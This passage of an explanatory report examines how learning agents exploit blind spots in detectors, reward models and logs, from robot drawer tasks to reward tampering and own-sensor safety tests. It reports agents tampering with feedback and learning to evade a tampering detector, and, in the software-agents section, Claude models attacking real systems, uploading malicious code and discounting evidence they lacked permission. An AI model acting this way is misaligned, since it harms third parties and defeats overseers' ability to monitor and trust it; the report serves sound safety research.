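Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, repeated the approach in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. They trained two safety checks, each on 1,000 steps of human oversight, using data from two kinds of agent. On examples held back from training, recall was 96% for one check and 100% for the other.

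A standard learning agent stepped into the water 188 times during training without a check and 157 times with one. An agent that also learned to predict the effects of its actions stepped in 100 times without a check and 22 times with one. The paper does not specify which check each agent used, but even a check with 96% recall should have produced a far larger drop than from 188 to 157.

One possible explanation is that the standard agent spent its time in situations that were rare in the held-out examples, where the check was weaker. A more mundane one is that it may have made many more attempts, because an agent can try again after its fatal step is blocked. The paper doesn't separate the two, and its figures are only weak evidence that recall on a test set overstates protection during training.

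### Rewards from a camera

Robot designers increasingly use visual reward models, which are networks that score a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. If such a model gives a high score to a failed attempt, it affects training in the same way as a detector that misses a person, because in both cases the agent's score does not reflect the bad outcome.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One set of training runs used scores from a reward model called Robometer. Another used the simulator's ground-truth record of whether the drawer had opened. The researchers then ran the resulting policies on a real arm and counted successes and "wrong-object failures", in which the robot opened a different drawer.

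| Training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer scores | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Ground truth | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Both kinds of training raised the robot's success rate, but training on Robometer scores also made it open the wrong drawer far more often, which the success rate alone would not show. Training on a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect in simulation.

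The reward model would also have done well on the usual test. Among the starting policy's attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure was high because most failed attempts achieved almost nothing and were easy to score correctly. As with the 97% recall in the three-route example, the average hides the one kind of case that training then makes more common.

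Wrong-drawer attempts became more common even though they scored slightly lower than successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Training makes a behaviour more frequent if it scores better than the behaviours it can replace, and wrong-drawer attempts mostly replaced fumbling. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of a block-stacking task would go wrong. The share of attempts that stacked the wrong block rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they picked and fell to zero in the other two.

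The rule comes from a formula for the best policy when training also penalises the agent for departing from its starting behaviour. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by *e*^(score/*β*), then rescales the results to add up to one. *β* sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller *β* means stronger optimisation. Suppose the robot initially takes the detour on 50% of trips, the short route from the front on 49%, and the short route from the blind angle on 1%.

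| *β* | Trips that endanger a person | Trips on which the detector reports one in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 48.6% |
| 20 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 3.7% |

Mild optimisation makes the robot much safer because it removes the frontal approach, which scores worst. Stronger optimisation moves trips from the detour to the blind angle. At a *β* of 2, the detector reports danger slightly less often than at a *β* of 20, but more than five times as many trips endanger someone. An overseer who sees only the detector's reports would have no reason to prefer the milder training. The long quiet period in Road Runner fits this pattern, although the agent there also needed time to find the corner by chance.

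Other recent experiments show that scores can rise with little true progress. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots started from random movements and tried to learn 40 handling tasks, mostly in simulation, with scores from a vision-language model as their only reward. They reached a success rate of at least 50% on only 7 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and on only 5 with Google's Gemini-3-Pro. In most failures, the judge gave a high score despite little true success. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were only partly in view, and gave credit when objects were merely close together or lined up.

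The researchers' own model, trained to judge progress in robot videos, got robots to the same level on 24 tasks. Its failures more often came from scores too flat or noisy to learn from. Training it on flawed performances as well as expert ones was important to this result. When Schroeder and colleagues left out the flawed ones, the model gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal, and robots exploited those scores much more. Both commercial judges now have stronger successors, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

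*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a simulated agent had to assemble a nut. The score from its vision-language model rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The individual mistakes behind such results can be simple. In *RoboReward* (2026), a real robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The final image showed the monkey held in the air above the towel, but Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on robot data, gave the attempt 5 out of 5.

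### Learned estimates of danger

In all these cases, safety or honest completion got in the way of the agent's task. The same gap can also mislead a policy whose only purpose is safety. *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies safety filters, which let a robot carry on with its task until they predict a failure, then switch to a fallback policy meant to prevent it. The filters learn inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's sensors will receive after each action.

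In their simulation, a small vehicle can drive onto a hot plate and burns if it stays too long. The researchers designed the colour camera so that burns become visible only after the vehicle leaves the plate. When they placed the cool, stationary vehicle on the plate, the fallback policy trained on colour images kept it there. Visible failures in the training data occurred only off the plate, so staying put was the best way to avoid them, and the vehicle burned without the camera showing it. A policy also trained on infrared images, which show heat, drove the vehicle off in time.

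A real arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate behaved similarly. The filter trained only on colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. The researchers then trained a version that received only colour images but learned to predict the infrared images too. It lifted the pan every time, so the robot did not need an infrared camera after training.

The average again looked reassuring, as a simple classifier reading the simulated colour images could tell safe moments from unsafe ones with 86% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But the images removed only about 18% of the uncertainty about whether the vehicle was safe, compared with about 91% for infrared. Kim and colleagues found that this reduction in uncertainty was a clearer warning sign of bad behaviour than the accuracy was. Among these experiments, their hot plate is the closest match to the warehouse, because the policy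 moves the danger to a place where the camera can't show it. It differs in that they built the blind spot on purpose and the vehicle itself burned.

Some safety filters fail because they have too little data on unusual actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model had no training data on one dangerous region. When the model predicted what would happen there, it produced images of the car back in a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions will rate driving into that region as safe.

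Choosing the highest-rated action makes these errors more likely to affect what the agent does. Suppose a filter estimates a safety value for each action, with positive values meaning safe. A robot has ten possible actions, each with a true value of −1, and the filter's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The filter would approve any given action about 16% of the time, but it would approve the highest-rated of the ten about 82% of the time. The filter's average accuracy is the same in both cases, but choosing the highest rating tends to select actions whose safety the filter overestimates.

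Seo and colleagues tested a remedy on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling it. The arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter and in 30% with an ordinary learned filter. A filter that also treated uncertain predictions as dangerous cut the failure rate to 20%. This filter intervened in about 38% of the arm's actions, up from 7%, and the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a related filter that grows more cautious as the world model's recent predictions turn out to be wrong.

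Agents that learn a running estimate of future safety costs have the same weakness. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) explains that when the estimate is too low in a dangerous state, the state looks "deceptively safe" and the agent explores it for reward. If the estimate is too high, the agent stays away. So even if the two errors are equally common on average, the agent visits the places where the estimate is too low. Those visits can correct the estimate if the agent then observes the true cost, but a robot that passes an undetected person never observes that cost.

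### From drawers to people

None of these experiments trained an agent against a detector of people, so extending their results from drawers and hot plates to a kneeling picker is an inference. There are reasons to think that training often wouldn't steer a robot towards blind spots. Many robots learn in simulation, where the software knows the position of every simulated person and can base the penalty on *H* itself, so the penalty gives the robot no reason to prefer the blind angle. The robot might still prefer that angle to save time if the simulation includes a safety check that slows it only when an imperfect detector fires, unless the true penalty outweighs the time saved. A robot whose policy stays fixed after installation also can't drift towards blind spots on the warehouse floor.

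The size of the blind spot also matters. In the construction scenes that Agarwal and colleagues rendered, recall was 55% for standing workers and about 38% for kneeling and other folded poses. With a penalty of 100, the short route past a kneeling worker would score only 12, so the robot would take the detour. The drop from 55% to 38% changes the robot's route only if the penalty is between about 18 and 26, whereas the drop from 99% to 5% in the three-route example changes it for any penalty between about 10 and 200. Moderately weak detection is therefore unlikely to steer a robot unless the designer sets the penalty rather low, but near-total blindness can do so across a wide range of penalties. The recall figures from the construction scenes are for single images, and nobody measured recall over whole encounters there.

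Researchers could test this directly without endangering anyone. They could put a real person-detection system into a simulator with realistic workers, penalise the robot only for detected encounters, and use the simulator's ground truth to count undetected encounters during training. A control group of robots, penalised for every encounter, detected or not, would show how much of any increase came from the detector. Agarwal and colleagues' rendered workers and Taiwo and Ekechi's simulated robots could serve as parts of this test, but it would also need a robot that learns.

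## When an agent has a reason not to look

An agent that learns by trial and error can drift towards the angles its detector misses. It can also stay unaware of people simply by not looking. A robot controls when it turns its camera, waits for a second image or stops at a corner. Each of these takes time, and what the robot finds may force it onto a slower route. Whether an agent that maximises a score will look depends on how the score counts harm.

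A designer can penalise harm the agent observes, harm it believes is likely, or harm that occurs. An agent's belief here is just the probability its model of the world assigns to something, given its observations so far.

Suppose a robot reaches a blind corner. Going straight on earns 10 points, and a detour earns 6. There is a person round the corner with probability 0.2, in which case going straight on would cause harm that subtracts 100 points. The robot can first stop and look, which subtracts 1 point and reveals for certain whether anyone is there. If it goes straight on without looking, it never finds out whether it hurt someone.

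A robot that looks will go straight on 80% of the time and take the detour 20%. It averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 1 = 8.2, and it never harms anyone, so the choice of penalty doesn't affect its average. The penalties differ only in how much they subtract for going straight on without looking.

| Penalty on | Straight on without looking | Detour without looking | Look, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
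| Observed harm | 10 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Believed harm | −10 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Actual harm | −10 | 6 | 8.2 |

A robot that doesn't look observes no harm, so the first penalty subtracts nothing and the robot keeps the full 10. The second penalty subtracts 0.2 × 100 = 20 for the risk itself. The third subtracts the same amount on average because the robot's belief of 20% is correct.

Under a penalty on observed harm, the robot would avoid looking even if no points were deducted for it. Looking would lower its average from 10 to 9.2, so the robot would gain by giving up as much as 0.8 points to have its camera covered. Under a penalty on believed harm, looking can't lower the average unless points are deducted for it, because the robot could ignore what it found and act as before. Its best option without looking is the detour, which averages 6. Looking would raise the average to 9.2 before any deduction,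 so it is worthwhile for a deduction of up to 3.2 points.

Robots often learn of harm without looking for it, for example when a bumper detects a collision. If the robot finds out about the harm it causes with probability *s*, going straight on without looking earns an average of 10 − 20*s* under the first penalty, which is less than 8.2 when *s* is above 9%. An agent therefore has an incentive not to look mainly when the harm would leave almost no trace in its observations, for example when a picker jumps out of the way and falls after the robot has passed.

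A penalty on believed harm doesn't make the robot look every time either. With these numbers, the robot does best to look when the chance that a person is present is between about 1% and 75%. Below that range it goes straight on, and above it, it takes the detour without looking, since it would probably take the detour after looking anyway.

A penalty on actual harm doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Outside a simulator, though, the designer would have to learn about the harm from a source such as accident reports, which come late and may leave out near misses.

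### The delusion box

A robot that pays to have its camera covered is a mild case of a problem that Ring and Orseau described in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. Observations from the world pass through the box before they reach the agent, which can program the box to replace them with anything it likes.

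Ring and Orseau consider four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. One is a reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal between 0 and 1 and programs the box to show a constant reward of 1. The agent may be unsure whether the box exists. If *P* is the probability that it does, and *r* is the average reward the agent would otherwise get, using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*). The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1 / (2 − *r*). This threshold is 67% for an average reward of 0.5 and 91% for an average of 0.9.

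An agent whose goal is defined by its observations programs the box to show that the goal has been reached. An agent that tries to predict its next input programs the box to show something predictable. Both agents blind themselves, because they must overwrite what they would otherwise have observed. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to change only the reward and can go on observing everything else.

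The fourth agent seeks knowledge, and it has no lasting use for the box because the output of its own program can't tell it anything new. It would look round every corner, but nothing in its objective would make it stop for a person there. Ring and Orseau also acknowledge that they don't give full proofs, calling what they offer "statements" and "arguments".

### Utility computed from a model of the world

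Hibbard replied a year later in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). He proposed that an agent should first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then compute its utility, the number it tries to maximise, from the state of the world in that model. He used his dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. Since he cares about the dogs themselves, he has a reason to avoid anything that would make his model of them wrong.

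For a single fact that is either true or false, Hibbard's formula weights the utility of each possibility by its probability. At the blind corner, going straight on scores 0.2 × (10 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10, the same as under the penalty on believed harm.

A robot that updates its beliefs correctly can't expect to lower its estimate of the chance that a person is present by choosing where to look. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is round a corner, looking will raise that estimate to 100% one time in five and lower it to zero the other four times, so the average is still 20%. The robot could escape the penalty only if it had a poor model or interpreted its evidence in a biased way.

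The designer has to define the utility before the agent has learned its model, so nobody knows yet how the model will represent a person. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as text descriptions, images or sounds, which it matches to structures in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He supports the proposal with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

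### Tampering with the reward's inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define input tampering more precisely. A reward calculation assumes some relationship between its observations and the facts that matter to the task. An agent tampers if it changes this relationship beyond the range the designer intended. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

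In the main example, an agent on a grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent can observe only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake stays there wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four tiles of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

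Not looking usually falls outside this definition. A robot that turns its head changes what it observes, but designers expect robots to do that. If an agent gets a high reward without altering the relationship, Everitt and colleagues class that as a different kind of gaming.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent has less reason to tamper with its observations when it needs the same observations to act and the reward is calculated from them. A robot that covered its only camera couldn't find the shelves. If the penalty comes from a separate safety camera, the robot loses nothing by blocking that camera, so the designer has to mount it where the robot can't interfere with it.

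One of their two remedies is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the grid, the reward could go only to an agent that follows the correct solution of stepping up, stepping right and stopping. A designer who knows the right moves could just program them, so this strict version has little practical use. A looser version would suit the blind corner. If the robot earns the 10 only when its history includes a clear view round the corner, going straight on without looking earns nothing, and looking becomes the best choice at 8.2.

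The other remedy, which develops Hibbard's idea, computes the reward from the agent's beliefs. In the grid, the agent observes the real diamonds before it has picked up any fakes. It can also clear its view later, because adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes. A model that learns to predict future observations must therefore track the real diamonds, and the reward can depend on those.

Rewarding an agent for its beliefs could give it a reason to alter the model that produces them. Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this reason disappears if the agent evaluates future situations with its current model. The reward calculation must also interpret the model correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the calculation interprets incorrectly.

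### When the model does not recognise people

Both remedies require observations that sometimes reveal the relevant facts. If no image distinguishes a kneeling picker from a shadow, training a model to predict images does not push it to represent the picker. The vehicle in Kim and colleagues' experiment burned on its hot plate for this reason.

A model can also misclassify an object. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) gives the example that if he modeled a pistol on a table as a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. Likewise, if a robot's model classifies kneeling pickers as boxes, a penalty for harming people won't apply to them, however well chosen the penalty is.

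This table shows the effects of such errors at the blind corner. In each row, the true chance that a person is there is 20%, and the robot chooses its actions using a penalty on the harm it believes it would cause.

| Robot's beliefs | True recall of a look | Best choice by those beliefs | Value it expects | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a person, perfect detector | 100% | Look, then choose | 8.2 | 8.2 |
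| 0.5% chance of a person, perfect detector | 100% | Straight on without looking | 9.5 | −10 |
| 20% chance of a person, perfect detector | 30% | Look, then choose | 8.2 | −5.2 |
| 20% chance of a person, detector with 30% recall | 30% | Detour | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, the robot behaves just as it would under a penalty on observed harm, although it has no incentive to avoid evidence. In the third, it gives up some reward to look, but it misses most of the people who are there and drives on, so rewarding it for looking would not have helped.

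The last robot is safe with the same poor detector because its model accounts for how often the detector misses people. If the robot's estimate of recall is accurate, looking is better than taking the detour only when recall is above about 89%. A belief-based penalty can therefore protect people the detector misses, but the robot needs a rough estimate of how often the detector misses people in each kind of place.

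### Approval that the agent cannot inflate

A designer can also have a supervisor rate actions by their likely consequences. A supervisor who knew of the 20% chance would give a rating of −10 to going straight on without looking. But the ratings reach the agent through a channel such as a file or a screen, and the agent might learn to interfere with that channel instead of earning good ratings.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor rates. At each step, the agent independently samples two actions from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

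Suppose an agent works on half of its steps and tampers with its ratings on the other half. The supervisor rates working at 5 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 20 to whatever rating the agent receives. In ordinary training, tampering scores 20 and working scores 5, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers on half of its steps regardless of which action it asks the supervisor to rate, so both ratings rise by 10 on average. Working then averages 15 and tampering 10, which preserves the true difference of 5.

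The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts all ratings by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails if an action raises its own rating more than the ratings of other actions. The ratings must also be accurate. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that people kneel in the aisle may approve of driving down it at full speed.

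The researchers tested the method in a 3D simulation in which an agent collects apples. The agent received feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it could push or throw. The true score in this table is the number of apples it collected.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
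| Rewards through the blocks, plus a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that maximises only its immediate rating has no reason to seek out the blocks, although it still tampered when it came across them. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with a second learning algorithm it cut tampering from 26% to 12% of episodes. The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with human supervisors.

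The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The researchers then used it in training, penalizing likely tampering and ending an episode as soon as the network's estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. The agent eventually learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the cut-off.

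This resembles the corner the Road Runner agent found, except that this agent evaded a check on its own feedback. The detector did help when the agent had nothing to gain from evading it. Adding it to training on the true rewards reduced tampering, presumably accidental in that case, from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining such detectors with training methods that don't reward undetected tampering. They also suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent.

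A rule requiring a robot to point its camera round a corner before driving on could have a similar loophole. If looking takes time and may lead to a detour, training might favour a quick swing of the camera that satisfies the rule but blurs the image.

### Software agents that discounted evidence

Software agents also have to establish facts that could require them to stop. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A model in this position should stop if it sees a sign that a target is real.

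In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library while repeatedly describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from that run separately to other copies of the same model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and didn't address the question in the rest. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

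An internal research model ran such tests at length and wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from that period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that judged each piece in isolation interpreted 66% that way. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned whether it had permission.

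These results show biased interpretation, but they don't prove that any model avoided evidence in order to carry on, and one experiment is evidence against that explanation. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from just before a key decision, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. If its stated belief had so little effect on its actions, it had little to gain from avoiding the evidence. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using that route, but in 22% of those runs it searched for a simulated alternative.

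The models may also have formed a habit of concluding that something is simulated, because many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, where that conclusion is usually correct. Another possible cause is that the models tended to continue whatever they were doing. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic didn't find a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which is some evidence that training didn't consistently reward them.

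Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents, and no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Other results make the model's sincerity less certain. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question included a promise that operators wouldn't read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Analyses of its internal activity also weakly suggested doubts it had not written down.

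The finding about concealment doesn't cover a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of that test's 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model acted dishonestly in the test and used fake identities to submit malicious code.

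The four incidents also show why it is hard to judge an agent by its stated beliefs. In July, Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept referring to a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. One of its automated monitors had a similar problem. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. A penalty on believed harm would have the same weakness if it took the agent's beliefs from what the agent writes.

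Designers can also reduce the incentive not to look by letting the agent keep more of its reward when it stops. At the blind corner, under a penalty on observed harm, a free look lowers the robot's average reward by 2 when the detour earns nothing, but by 0.8 when the detour earns 6. Anthropic tried something similar by rerunning the internal research model with a penalty-free way to end a task that it could no longer complete. When the reruns started from the point where its original target went offline, the model took this option within four turns every time. When they started from the later point where it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in 40% of reruns.

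Training can teach the same lesson. Anthropic has built tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of alignment tasks, the category these belong to, averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better. The final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1.

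## Why tests that use the agent's own sensors can pass an unsafe agent

A safety test could catch an agent that has drifted into a blind spot, or learned not to look, before it hurts anyone. But many safety tests are own-sensor tests, which judge the agent using its own sensors or perception. For example, a warehouse operator might search a robot's log for moments when a person was within two metres and the robot was going too fast. If the robot's detector misses the person, the log contains no such moment, so the same failure that makes the robot dangerous also lets it pass the test.

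An overseer may be reassured to read that the robot drove smoothly, the safety check never fired, nobody came near, and the score was perfect. These results all follow from one error by the detector, so together they are no better evidence of safety than its empty list of people alone. Adding more measures doesn't help if they are calculated from the same list. The shortest distance to a detected person, the number of emergency stops and the time to the nearest predicted collision all look excellent when the detector reports nobody.

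### Recorded harm and true harm

The effect on a test result is simple to write down:

recorded harm rate = true harm rate × chance that the log records a harmful event

A detector's recall can be very different from the chance that the log records a dangerous approach. Suppose an operator tests a robot for 10,000 hours in a quiet warehouse, where it has 1,900 encounters with people. Recall is 99%, so the detector reports 1,881 of these people and misses 19. The robot passes all 19 at full speed. It slows down for the people it detects, but brakes too late for one of them. The log records only the late braking, which is 5% of the 20 dangerous approaches.

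A robot that detects a person usually avoids endangering them, so most of the remaining danger is to people it misses. The better the robot responds to its detections, the smaller the share of the danger that appears in the log. This would be true even if the robot had no tendency to go where it is more likely to miss people.

The next table shows what would happen if the operator changed one part of this robot at a time.

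| Robot | People missed | Late braking | Dangerous approaches | Entries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 99% recall | 19 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Braking fault repaired | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Recall raised to 99.9% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Recall lowered to 95% | 95 | 1 | 96 | 1 |

An operator who relied on the log would choose the robot with repaired brakes, although the repair prevents one dangerous approach and the better detector prevents 17. The operator would also see no sign in the log of the update that lowers recall to 95% and makes the robot almost five times as dangerous.

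An empty log is even easier to misread. If each of the 20 dangerous approaches has a 5% chance of entering the log, the expected number of entries is one, but the log will be empty about 36% of the time. Engineers often interpret an empty log using the rule of three, which sets the 95% upper bound on the event rate at about 3/*n* after *n* hours without an event. The rule works because a test that would record three events on average has only about a 5% chance of recording none. For 10,000 hours, the bound is 0.0003 per hour, or three dangerous approaches over the whole test, when in this example there were actually 20.

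The rule assumes that the log records every event. If it records only a share *c* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*c* × *n*), so no amount of testing gives a bound if *c* is zero. With *c* at 5%, the bound is 0.006 per hour, twenty times higher, which allows for up to 60 dangerous approaches in 10,000 hours. To bring it back to 0.0003, the operator would need 200,000 hours without an entry, or nearly 23 years of continuous running by one robot.

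The 5% can't be estimated from the log alone, because the log contains only the approaches that the agent recorded. Someone has to count dangerous approaches using an independent reference, such as footage from a separate camera that people review, and check how many are also in the log. That estimate is uncertain too. If reviewers counted 100 dangerous approaches in the footage and found five of them in the log, the true share could plausibly be as low as 2%, which would raise the bound to 0.015 per hour.

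### Incident counts from cars

A log can also lose events after the sensors have registered them. A crash appears in a manufacturer's statistics only if it leaves a trace in the car's data, the car transmits the data, and the manufacturer counts the crash. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the statistics contain about half of the crashes.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that Tesla does not learn of every crash that involves Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. A Tesla can send crash data only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives. Even then, Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive device, such as a seat-belt tightener. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 involved an airbag going off. That figure covers all makes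 of car, so it doesn't measure how many Autopilot crashes Tesla missed.

The loss is also systematic, because a crash that destroys a car's communication equipment sends no data. An automated count may therefore leave out some of the worst crashes. A letter to NHTSA from two US senators, released by Senator Markey's office (2026), cites a report that this has happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. The senators also object to how Tesla counts crashes that involve Full Self-Driving (FSD), its more advanced system, which a driver must still supervise. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was active in the last five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards danger and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, Tesla doesn't count it as an FSD crash.

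In NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, investigators studied videos from the cars' cameras, data logs and other records of crashes between 2018 and August 2022. Much of this evidence came from the cars themselves, but people interpreted it. They examined 109 crashes in which a car hit something in its path and there was enough data to judge when the hazard came into view. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact.

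### Replaying old logs

Developers often test new software in a simulator that replays journeys from earlier logs. This lets them try thousands of hours of real situations without putting anyone at risk. The problems this test can find depend on what they replay.

If the log stored the raw camera images, the new software can run its own detector on them, and an improved detector may find a picker whom the old one missed. But if the log stored only the detected objects and their movements, the simulator builds its world from that list. A picker whom the old detector never reported doesn't exist in that world, so the simulated robot can drive through the place where the picker was kneeling, and the simulator will record no collision.

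In the quiet warehouse, a replay built from detected objects would contain 1,881 of the 1,900 people. It would show one dangerous approach with the original software and none with the repaired brakes. The developer might reasonably announce that the update had eliminated every dangerous approach in 10,000 hours of real operation, but the actual number would have fallen only from 20 to 19.

Late detections cause a subtler problem. Suppose a picker first appears in the log when the robot is a metre away and moving quickly. In the replay, the picker suddenly appears at that distance, too close for any planner to stop in time. An engineer may then discard the case as a simulation fault or classify the collision as unavoidable, although a better detector could have prevented it.

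Raw images also have limits, because they show the scene only from the path the robot took. If the new software chooses another aisle or turns a corner more sharply, the simulator must generate images from the new position, and its model of the scene may again leave out anyone who was missing from the log. Developers can reduce this problem by processing the log after the journey, when they can also use images from later moments. A picker who was hard to recognise from the front may be obvious from the other side once the robot has passed, and software can then add the picker to the earlier part of the log. This works only for people whom the robot's sensors captured clearly at some point.

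### Labels with the same gaps

Tests of the detector itself usually rely on labels, which mark the objects in a recording and serve as the ground truth. Labeling by hand is slow, so annotators often start from a detector's output and correct it. Annotators can then overlook people the detector missed.

Suppose 100 people appear in a set of images. A detector finds 80, and annotators who review its output add 10 of the 20 it missed. The labels now contain 90 people, so the detector's measured recall is 80 out of 90, or 89%, although its true recall is 80%. A second detector that finds all 100 people would correctly score 100% recall, but the test would also count ten false alarms, one for each real person without a label. A developer trying to reduce false alarms might even raise the second detector's confidence threshold until it no longer detected those people.

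Published driving data has gaps of this kind. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes Fixy, a tool that searches for labelling errors by combining evidence from successive observations of an object. The researchers also checked a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft by hand and found errors in 32 of 46 scenes. One scene lacked labels for 24 objects. Fixy ranks suspected errors separately for each type of object, and 18 of the 24 were in the top ten for their type. Another example involves a motorcycle close to the self-driving car, where an error matters most for planning.

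The study shows that labels can omit many real objects, including vehicles. It doesn't establish that detectors miss the same objects, which would be a more serious problem. Measured recall will still be roughly right if annotators overlook people at random, but it will be too high if they overlook the dark, distant and folded figures that the detector also misses.

A test set can also exclude hard-to-detect people before anyone labels them. If a developer used the filter that Agarwal and colleagues examined to select both training and test images, the test set would contain few of the folded postures missing from the training set, and the detector would score higher.

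### Self-diagnosis of degraded cameras

An agent can monitor its own sensors as it works, instead of relying on tests done in advance, and warn someone when the images become too poor. This is difficult for a camera system because the detector may find no objects either when the road is empty or when thick fog hides them. The monitoring software has to tell these cases apart, so it is also a detector and sometimes misses poor images.

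Suppose glare or fog impairs a car's cameras for 1% of its driving time, and the software detects 90% of those periods. For 0.1% of its driving time, the car has neither adequate vision nor a warning. Its log will show impaired cameras for 0.9% of the time and record the rest, including that 0.1%, as normal driving.

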